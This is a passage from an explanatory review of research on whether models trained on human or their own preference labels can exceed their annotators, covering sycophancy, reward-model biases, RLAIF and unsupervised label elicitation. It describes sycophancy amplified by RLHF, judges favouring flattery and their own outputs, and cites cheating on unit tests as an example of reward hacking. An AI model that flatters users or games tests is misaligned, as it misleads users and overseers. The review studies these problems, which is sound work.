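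With several experts, the imitator's probability for an answer is the share of experts who would give it, so choosing the most probable answer is the same as taking a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model outperforms every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when the winning answers are better on average than the best expert's answers. A wrong answer could win if the experts who were mistaken all chose it.

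The researchers tested the theory on chess. From about a billion games on the website Lichess, they made three training sets, one each for players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained models with 50 million parameters to continue the written record of a game, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. They rated each model on 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three different levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

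At the low temperature, the lowest-rated model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that a vote removes occasional blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players involves more than random mistakes. The moves in the 1500 dataset were also less varied, although the team could measure this only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames. If this explanation is right, good players fall short of better ones partly because of habits they share, which a vote among them cannot correct.

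A reward model always gives the higher score to the answer it estimates the majority prefers, so preference training benefits from the vote without a special temperature. But a preference pair has only two possible labels, so wrong votes all go to the same label instead of being split among many alternatives, as they can be in chess. The majority is therefore right only where each annotator is right more than half the time.

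### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of random errors skill denoising and describe two other ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. In the denoising test, each of 100 experts was right about 20% of the facts, and their mistakes were independent. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer, because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives.

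The second route, skill selection, can work even when non-experts share a misconception, which Abreu and colleagues say they often do. It requires people to write more about what they know. For two experts, $a$ and $b$, a necessary condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is the average quality of $a$'s answers to question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of training examples on that question that come from $a$. On average, the expert who is better on a question must also supply more of the examples. In the simulation, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

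Pretraining text has some of this structure, since doctors write more about medicine than most people do, but preference labels usually don't. If a project assigns pairs to annotators at random, the second bracket is zero and the condition fails. Assigning pairs by expertise could help a lot. Suppose that on the difficult pairs from the voting example, one annotator in ten is a specialist who is right 95% of the time. Since the average is 40%, the others must be right about 34% of the time. If specialists supplied half of the labels on those pairs, 64% of the labels would be right, and the majority would switch to the correct answer.

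The third route, skill generalization, combines facts that no single expert knew together. For example, one expert might know who a person's mother is, and another where she was born. When asked for the mother's birthplace, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate step first, it was right more than 60% of the time. Only this route produces answers that none of the experts could have given. A judge might use it to spot an error that no annotator would recognise, but the experiment did not test judgments of preference pairs.

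### Shared errors in human judgments

Three tendencies could produce shared errors in preference labels: liking long answers, trusting confident ones, and favouring those that agree with the user.

The evidence on length is mixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that people had a consistent but modest tendency to choose the longer answer. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since longer answers can contain more useful information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from content by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time. For each feature, three people compared the answers in each of 100 pairs.

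People slightly disliked the exaggerated versions on average across the five features, with a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices. But in ordinary training data, when only one of two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

Confident wording seems to make people less critical. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves and compared the errors they found with those annotators reported. Annotators missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the careful checks found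 fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this alone doesn't show which influenced the other.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of tone in an experiment with 800 participants. Each participant read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about an image and said whether the reasoning contained an error. Some explanations were sound, while others lacked a necessary step or contained a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers randomly assigned each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones.

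These averages seem too low to cover only the flawed explanations, so they probably include false alarms on the sound ones. Still, the effect of tone was greatest for missing steps, which were real errors. Participants' trust in the system hardly changed with tone, so asking annotators how much they trust an answer wouldn't reveal the problem.

Preferences about tone also depend on who is labelling. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predicted people's choices in seven datasets, after leaving out questions with objectively correct answers and adjusting for length. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 percentage points less likely to win. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers were 8 points more likely to win. In PRISM, whose participants discussed contentious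 topics, answers that asserted a definite opinion instead of staying neutral were 8 points less likely to win. These are correlations, but they suggest that some errors are shared only within one group of annotators. Combining groups might cancel part of such an error, though Movva and colleagues warn that mixing conflicting preferences can affect a model in unexpected ways.

### Agreement with the user

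The third tendency has the most detailed theory. Sycophancy means endorsing what a user believes even when it is false. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), in its review of earlier work, lists agreement with the user's beliefs among the features that best predict human preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a preference passes from annotators to a model. For a prompt $x$ that contains a false belief, let $y_1$ be an answer that agrees with it and $y_0$ one that corrects it. They measure annotators' bias as the average

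$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right]$$

If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, an ideal reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. $B(x)$ can be negative even if annotators prefer the agreeing answer on most pairs. For example, it is slightly negative if they favour the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth. A few corrections that nearly everyone recognises as better can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

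Training then magnifies whatever gap remains. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time on every such pair, which gives it a lead of 0.2 points. The ideal update multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. If the model starts by agreeing with the false belief 30% of the time, that share rises to 34% with $\beta = 1$, and to 76% with $\beta = 0.1$. The model's existing knowledge gives some protection. If it had started by agreeing only 1% of the time, the update with $\beta = 0.1$ would have raised that to 7%.

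To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added wrong suggestions from the user to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the team then selected the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers, choosing from a larger number increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Extra votes have a similarly mixed effect in the example with shared errors.

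### When a model ranks its own answers

Self-rewarding training can go wrong in the same way, because its update also multiplies probabilities according to a judge's scores. The judge may have averaged out its annotators' random errors, so its labels can be more accurate than theirs. But if the judge has also learned their shared errors, each round of training rewards those errors again. In the sycophancy example, ten updates with $\beta = 1$ and an unchanged judge would have the same effect as the single update with $\beta = 0.1$.

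Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare AI answers. The users tended to vote against refusals, even when the other answer was harmful, and the model learned the same preference. It scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, so its training had made it consistently favor answers the test counts as wrong.

Models can also have stronger biases than the people whose choices they are meant to predict. In the rewritten pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the exaggerated features correlated on average +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. When used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. On flattery, these judges would have been a worse source of labels than people, although Shapira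 and colleagues see their own results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or supervision by models, partly to avoid annotators' biases. Newer models have since replaced all three judges.

Unlike human annotators, model judges also have a self-preference bias, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a model's tendency to favour its own answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measured how much more each judge favoured answers from its own model or model family than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. The result was positive for most combinations of judge and generator. In self-rewarding training, the model writes all the answers, so a uniform bonus for its own work wouldn't affect the ranking, but a preference for its own most typical style would, because some of its answers are more typical than others.

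A known bias can be reduced, but the correction can introduce other errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on additional pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always labelled worse. The models' disagreement with people's majority choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but on flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already favoured flattery less than people did. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that developers' attempts to remove a preference for long answers could leave reward models preferring short wrong answers to long correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing one bias can redirect training towards another, and names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes for length.

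Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the scores that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with a 0.2-point lead, that change is a 0.2-point penalty for agreeing with a false belief. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting agreement and knowing which beliefs are false, and biased preference labels don't provide either. A self-trained judge would have to get that knowledge from pretraining.

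The experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that such knowledge can be present but unused. Six models looked for errors in the same explanations as the human participants and, like them, missed omissions more often than contradictions or invented details. The models detected 31% of omissions when given a generic instruction to look for errors and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error, with no increase in false alarms. The improvement depended on a prompt from someone who already knew which errors the models tended to miss.

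## Whether a model's own labels can beat human labels

A judge that learns from human labels can pick up its annotators' shared errors. One way to avoid this is to replace the human preference labels with labels from another model or from the model being trained. To compare the two sources, researchers can train two copies of a model on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with a model's labels, and see which does better.

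### AI labels in place of human ones

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made this comparison at Google. A large model, PaLM 2 Large, estimated which of two answers was better. The team averaged its estimates over both orders of the answers. A reward model learned from these labels, and a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, trained against that reward model. A second copy of the small model went through the same steps with human labels. People then ranked the answers from both copies and from a baseline without preference training:

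| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels beat the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Labels from a model of the same size beat the baseline | 68% | Not tested |
| Direct scores from a model of the same size beat the baseline | 74% | 66% |

AI labels did better than human labels on harmlessness. People judged 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained with AI labels, compared with 76% for human labels and 64% for the baseline. But *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, describes later work in which AI feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct.

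The last two rows of the table are closer to self-rewarding training. For the direct scores, the small model rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the model gave 7 a 60% probability and 8 a 40% probability, the score would be 7.4. Averaging avoids most of the ties that a coarse scale causes. In the helpful-dialogue test, the scoring model was identical to the starting version of the model being trained, so that model improved using only its own judgments.

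These results show that AI labels can be about as useful as human ones, but not that the AI labels were more accurate. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much.

### Adding self-made pairs to human ones

Self-made pairs can also supplement human labels instead of replacing them. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested this on reward models in *West-of-N*. They trained a judge on half of the human labels that Stiennon and colleagues had collected for Reddit summaries. For each post in the other half, a language model wrote 64 summaries, and a tournament scored by the judge picked the best and the worst, which became a new preference pair. They then trained a reward model on equal numbers of human and self-made pairs.

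| Training data for the reward model | Agreement with held-out human labels | Win rate of the summaries it picked |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of two random summaries | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus the best of 64 against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus the best of 64 against the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

In the last column, each reward model picked a summary from 64 candidates, and a separate model trained on other human labels compared that summary with an ordinary one.

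Two random summaries are often close in quality, and a judge makes most of its mistakes on close pairs. The best and worst of 64 summaries are usually far apart. Pace and colleagues prove that if the judge's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the chance that a best-and-worst pair is labeled correctly approaches at least $1-2\epsilon$ as the number of candidates grows. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that bound is 80%. The proof assumes that the candidates eventually include a pair whose correct order is certain.

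The rise from 70.9% to 72.5% only brought the reward model level with the judge that ran the tournaments, which already agreed with 72.5% of the held-out labels. The judge compared answers side by side, which made it more accurate than an ordinary reward model. The self-made pairs helped more with the quality of the summaries. In GPT-4's judgment, a model trained against the reward model in the last row wrote better summaries than one trained against a reward model that had learned from all the human labels. One likely reason is that the self-made pairs came from the model about to be trained, whereas many of the human-labelled summaries came from other models.

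### Labels that predict one another

All these judges had learned from human labels or come from developers who used human data to train them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead started from models that had only been pretrained. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of unlabelled claims and marks each one true or false. For a preference pair, the claim is that answer A is more helpful and harmless than answer B. ICM looks for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another, using the score

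$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;-\; \sum_{i,j} c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)$$

Here $D$ is the set of claims $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. To find the probability of one label, the program puts all the other labelled claims into the model's prompt as examples. The function $c$ is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$, usually 50, sets the balance between the two parts.

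Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests, which means cheating on a program's automatic checks, is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the score works:

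| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | What they imply | Probability of each label, given the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 95% | −10 |
| True, False, True, False | Lying and hacking tests are more harmless | 70% | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | Honesty is more harmless, but so is hacking tests | 40% | −183 |
| True, True, True, True | Two contradictions | 99% | −6 |

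The last row scores highest because identical labels are very easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is small. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so their search removes them directly, and the first row then scores highest. The second row is just as consistent, and it scores lower only because the model has already learned something about what "harmless" means. ICM therefore can't teach a model a new concept, but it can apply one that the model learned in pretraining.

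The number of possible label sets doubles with every claim, so ICM can't check them all. It starts by labeling eight claims at random. At each step, it picks a claim, assigns the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions, which may change earlier labels. ICM keeps the change if the score rises. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad start. With the team's settings, the chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 falls from 61% at the first step to about 1% after 2,000 steps. In one test, starting with eight wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately.

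The process resembles sharpening, but it applies to a whole set of labels instead of single answers. The limit on information still holds because the labels come from what the model learned in pretraining.

### The results

Wen and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 models learn from different sets of labels and measured their accuracy on new examples:

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Comparison labels |
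|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5%, one annotator per pair |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5%, correct labels |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0%, correct labels |
| Checking school arithmetic solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1%, correct labels |

The model beat people most clearly on the gender task. Each example paired a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the correct answers came from the bloggers' own profiles. Five annotators with long experience of reading and writing were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. The model reached about 80% with its own labels, and did much worse when it learned from the annotators' labels on 48 other pairs. This shows that a model can label more accurately than its annotators when their task is hard and pretraining has covered the subject well.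 It doesn't show that the model beat the best people, because the annotators weren't specialists in analysing style.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) gives another case where human labels limited models' performance. It studies systems that decide which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. For a decade, the standard systems had scored between 79% and 83%. After a frontier model relabelled their human-annotated training data, retraining the same systems raised their scores by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. The labelling model was far more capable than the systems that learned from it, so this is evidence about the quality of human labels, not about self-training.

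### One annotator or four

The Alpaca result matters most for preference training. Each training pair had a label from one person, but the correct label for each test pair was the majority vote of four. The result shows that a model can learn to predict a group's preferences better from its own labels than from one human label per pair. It doesn't show that the model's judgment is better than the group's, because the test counts every disagreement with the group as a mistake.

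The training set had no majority votes, so the experiment also can't show whether ICM would have beaten a model trained on the votes of four people. ICM beat human labels by 2.5 percentage points, or about 23 of the 933 test pairs. That was more than the variation between training runs, but it is still a small difference on one dataset.

Wen and colleagues note that GPT-4o's labels did no better than the human ones, and suggest that the human data used to train commercial models may limit how well those models judge. The figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit an unrelated weakness in GPT-4o's judging.

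The rate at which a model agrees with people doesn't show which is right when they disagree. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a model's labels matched 68% of the human votes in a large set from LMArena. Human annotators often agree with one another at about that rate, so some of the mismatches are probably mistakes by the voters.

### Why equally accurate labels can be worse

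Wen and colleagues tested whether pretrained models learn well from any labels that are mostly right. They made other label sets with the same accuracy as ICM's but with the errors placed at random, and the models did substantially better with ICM's labels.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same thing when they used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as Jordanians or US Republicans. They put the labelled examples in the model's prompt. On two sets of survey questions, the model was about eight points more accurate with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose errors were scattered. On one of those sets, the model did no better with the scattered errors than with no examples.

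Suppose two sets of labels are each 80% correct. In the first, the errors are random, which makes the task harder to recognise. In the second, the errors all come from one slightly wrong idea of the task. The model can apply that idea to new examples and be right about 80% of the time. ICM tends to produce labels of the second kind. That makes them good training data, but the remaining errors are ones the model is already inclined to make, so training on these labels is unlikely to correct those errors.

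### An assistant trained on its own labels

Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Thousands of long conversations wouldn't fit in a prompt, so they changed the method. They divided 5,000 preference pairs into groups, trained a model on the labels of all but one group, and had it relabel the remaining group. They repeated this for every group and used the final labels to train a reward model. They then trained one assistant against that reward model for 250,000 episodes, and another against a reward model built from Anthropic's production-quality human labels.

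The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, at about 2.5 times the other's speed on chat. The production reward model for Claude 4 Opus assigned the scores, and people might have ranked the assistants differently.

The results for the reward models themselves were less favourable to ICM. With Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average on RewardBench than the one trained on ICM's labels for the same pairs. On two difficult parts of the test, where most of the reward models were close to chance, the human-trained one reached 66%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, ICM was slightly ahead. When the human-trained reward model had only 512 labels, ICM was ahead by 6% with Sonnet and 15% with Haiku.

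ICM beat human labels when there were few of them or when each came from one crowdworker, but not when a capable model had thousands of careful human labels to learn from. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to beat human labels again once models are far better than people at the task.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, investigated which parts of ICM made it effective. They found that much simpler methods performed close to it. On Alpaca, prompting with one randomly labelled example gave accuracy within a percentage point of prompting with many correctly labelled examples. Training on the model's first guesses, after removing contradictions, nearly matched training on the correct labels for both Alpaca and arithmetic. For arithmetic, prompting with randomly labelled examples gave only about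 61% accuracy, compared with 68% for correctly labelled ones. The team tried to narrow that gap with bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round serve as examples for the next. It took at least two rounds to improve accuracy much.

The team had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the program had finished 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems. Wen's team had repeated its experiments several times, and one member had reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model, so the results are probably not a fluke. But the method is risky to use where there are no correct labels to check against, because a sudden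 collapse in accuracy could go unnoticed.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found two problems with the original tests. The prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama tends to predict a number, and removing the space improved accuracy without any training. This may explain some of ICM's apparent advantage over simple prompting. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule gave the method a little outside information by linking answers that had the same correct label. A model that could correctly label one false answer could therefore label the linked answers correctly too.

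Alpaca and the arithmetic dataset contain more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. In the most important result for human labels, training on all of these examples with the datasets' labels raised accuracy by about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size, partly because of the computation it requires. Each step needs a new prediction for every existing label, so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the computation.

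### Moral judgments and step-by-step reasoning

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) extended ICM to everyday moral questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On a sample of 2,024 crowdsourced judgments, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with all four models tested. Three of the models did slightly better when trained on those labels than when trained on human ones.

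ICM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on commonsense moral questions from 67% with plain prompting to 96%, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. As with Alpaca, people's verdicts served as the correct answers, so the experiment couldn't have shown that a model's moral judgment was better than theirs.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) covers models that score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Labelling steps by hand is slow because annotators have to find the exact step where the reasoning goes wrong. The paper's reward models, trained without step labels or known final answers, were competitive with models trained on experts' annotations. They were useful for choosing and training answers even when they didn't identify the faulty step exactly.

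### Preferences that the model can't guess

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and made pairs in which only one poem did. The prompt asked which poem was better, without mentioning the sun. ICM did no better than chance because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that preference, which a few human labels would have revealed.

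Real preferences are rarely so arbitrary, but a model may have learned some people's views much less well than others'. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked about as well as survey answers on average, with 71.7% accuracy against 71.2% on questions from 13 countries. Plain prompting did as well or better for Nigeria, Russia and Brazil. The smallest model they tried, OLMo-3-7B, got worse with ICM's examples on three of four datasets.

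A little human input helped where ICM did worst. Mahbub and colleagues added four true survey answers for Nigeria, chosen from the questions on which ICM was least certain, and ran it again to infer the rest. Accuracy on new questions reached 70%, compared with 42% when the four answers were chosen at random. They attribute ICM's weak results for some countries to gaps in the pretraining data, but Britain was also among the three lowest scorers, and English-language text covers it well.

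### When another feature stands out more than the truth

The model's idea of a good poem doesn't include a sun-lover's taste. A harder problem arises when the model has learned the right concept but picks up another one more easily. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, along with probes, which look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates true claims from false ones. They didn't test ICM itself or any method that retrains the whole model.

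In one experiment, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to an arithmetic problem. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods seemed to favour the professor's choice because agreement with an authority influenced the model more than correctness did.

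Clear instructions weren't enough to prevent this. Another dataset had political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two were unrelated. Nearly every method still sorted the statements mainly by their politics, even when the prompt was to judge their accuracy. An ensemble of probes was the exception, but it didn't solve a similar problem with online comments. Most methods there detected toxicity at least as well as the sexual content they were supposed to find.

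Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data. They collected sequences of ten computer commands, some harmless and some that downloaded and ran malicious software. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random harmless sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were harmless, as they might be in practice, no method that relied on those sequences scored above 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

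Unbalanced training data didn't always make the probes worse. On arithmetic, some did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, though they did much worse when every solution was right.

The last test mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions. The researchers measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the arithmetic solutions:

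$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Here $G$ is the set of scores for arithmetic and $X$ is an equal mixture of arithmetic and political scores. The result is 50% if arithmetic and political claims receive the same spread of scores, and it approaches 100% if the political scores cluster at the arithmetic average. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, although some distinguished correct from incorrect arithmetic well. According to the team's later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

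Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped in some of these tests but not reliably. The researchers could see each failure because they had the correct labels. A developer using the same methods on work that people can't check might get consistent, confident labels with no sign that the model had sorted the claims by politics instead of truth.

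## Whether gains continue over repeated rounds

Most experiments have trained a model on its own labels only once or twice, but self-rewarding training is meant to run for many rounds, each starting from the better model the last one produced. Yuan and colleagues stopped after three iterations with win rates still rising, so their experiment couldn't show when the gains would stop. In most of the longer experiments done later, the gains shrank to almost nothing within a few rounds, and some models finished well below their best performance.

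### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could learn from its own judgments before any training takes place. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from a generator $f$, such as the share that are correct. A judge $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and a rule $w$ turns the scores into weights, for example by keeping answers that score at least 8 out of 10 and dropping the rest. The generation-verification gap is the gain in quality:

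$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the generator's output after weighting. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 40 right and 60 wrong. It then judges them and accepts 30 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 10 points. Training the model to imitate the accepted answers can raise its accuracy from 40% to about 50%, or less if it doesn't fully learn to reproduce them.

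If the judge kept accepting 75% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, three more rounds would raise accuracy to 60%, 69% and then 77%. But the model now mostly writes the kinds of answers the judge accepts. If the judge always gave the same verdict on the same answer, and training reproduced the accepted answers exactly, the judge would accept everything in the second round, and the gap would be zero with half of the answers still wrong. Real verdicts vary and training is inexact, so some of the gap can last beyond one round. Once it closes, further progress requires a judge that can find fault with answers it used to accept.

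The gap also depends on how much room the model has to improve. A model that is right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one point. Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible there and averages the results. If all the prompts in the example were alike, the relative gap would be 10 points out of a possible 60, or 17%.

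### Which tasks have a gap

The team measured the gap in pretrained models from 2023 and 2024, all far weaker than today's. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. On school arithmetic, when the models judged answers by giving brief reasons and a score out of 10, the relative gap rose from 1.6% for the smallest Qwen-2 model to 14.3% for the largest, and from 0.4% to 12.2% for Llama 2. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining. The gap in points showed no such trend, because larger models had fewer mistakes left to catch. The pattern was less regular with other judging prompts and did not appear in two of the three families of instruction-trained models tested.

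Arithmetic turned out to be a favourable case. This table gives accuracy and the gap, in percentage points, for the Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and on Sudoku puzzles with a four-by-four grid:

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
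| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On trivia, judging adds little because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving one. On Sudoku, only some of the largest models gained anything, even though large puzzles are very hard to solve and checking a finished grid only means confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or block. Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 5.5 points, but Llama 3 70B had none. An easy check helps only if the model can carry it out, and Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining exposes models to many checked arithmetic solutions but few checked Sudoku grids.

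### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that newer models do show a gap for facts, but only at certain stages of learning. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to tell whether a statement of a fact was true before they could answer a question about it. With enough further training, the gap usually closed.

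Training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to recall the invented facts much faster than the ability to recognise them. When the researchers changed the answer to a fact and trained on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as true, which leaves a model acting as judge with no basis for ranking one above the other.

Davidson and colleagues saw similar stages in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they tested them on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score about 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. If it could reject its own wrong answers that reliably, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87% ($0.40/0.46$). The real gain would probably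 be much smaller, because a model is likely to find its own wrong answer more plausible than one that somebody else made up.

The study didn't test self-training, but its results suggest that self-training could help with facts a model has half learned or half forgotten, and would do little for facts it knows well or has never seen. More reasoning didn't meaningfully change how many facts the two companies' models recalled.

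### Gains that end after two or three rounds

Song and colleagues also ran repeated rounds with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On school arithmetic, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and on competition mathematics within about four. The gap didn't last longer in the larger models. When the judge gave only the probability of the word "Correct", without reasoning first, the gap nearly disappeared after one round.

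Accuracy alone would have made the results look better. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than their gap because training also taught them to present answers in the format the test required. That part of the gain does not repeat in later rounds.

### Loss of variety

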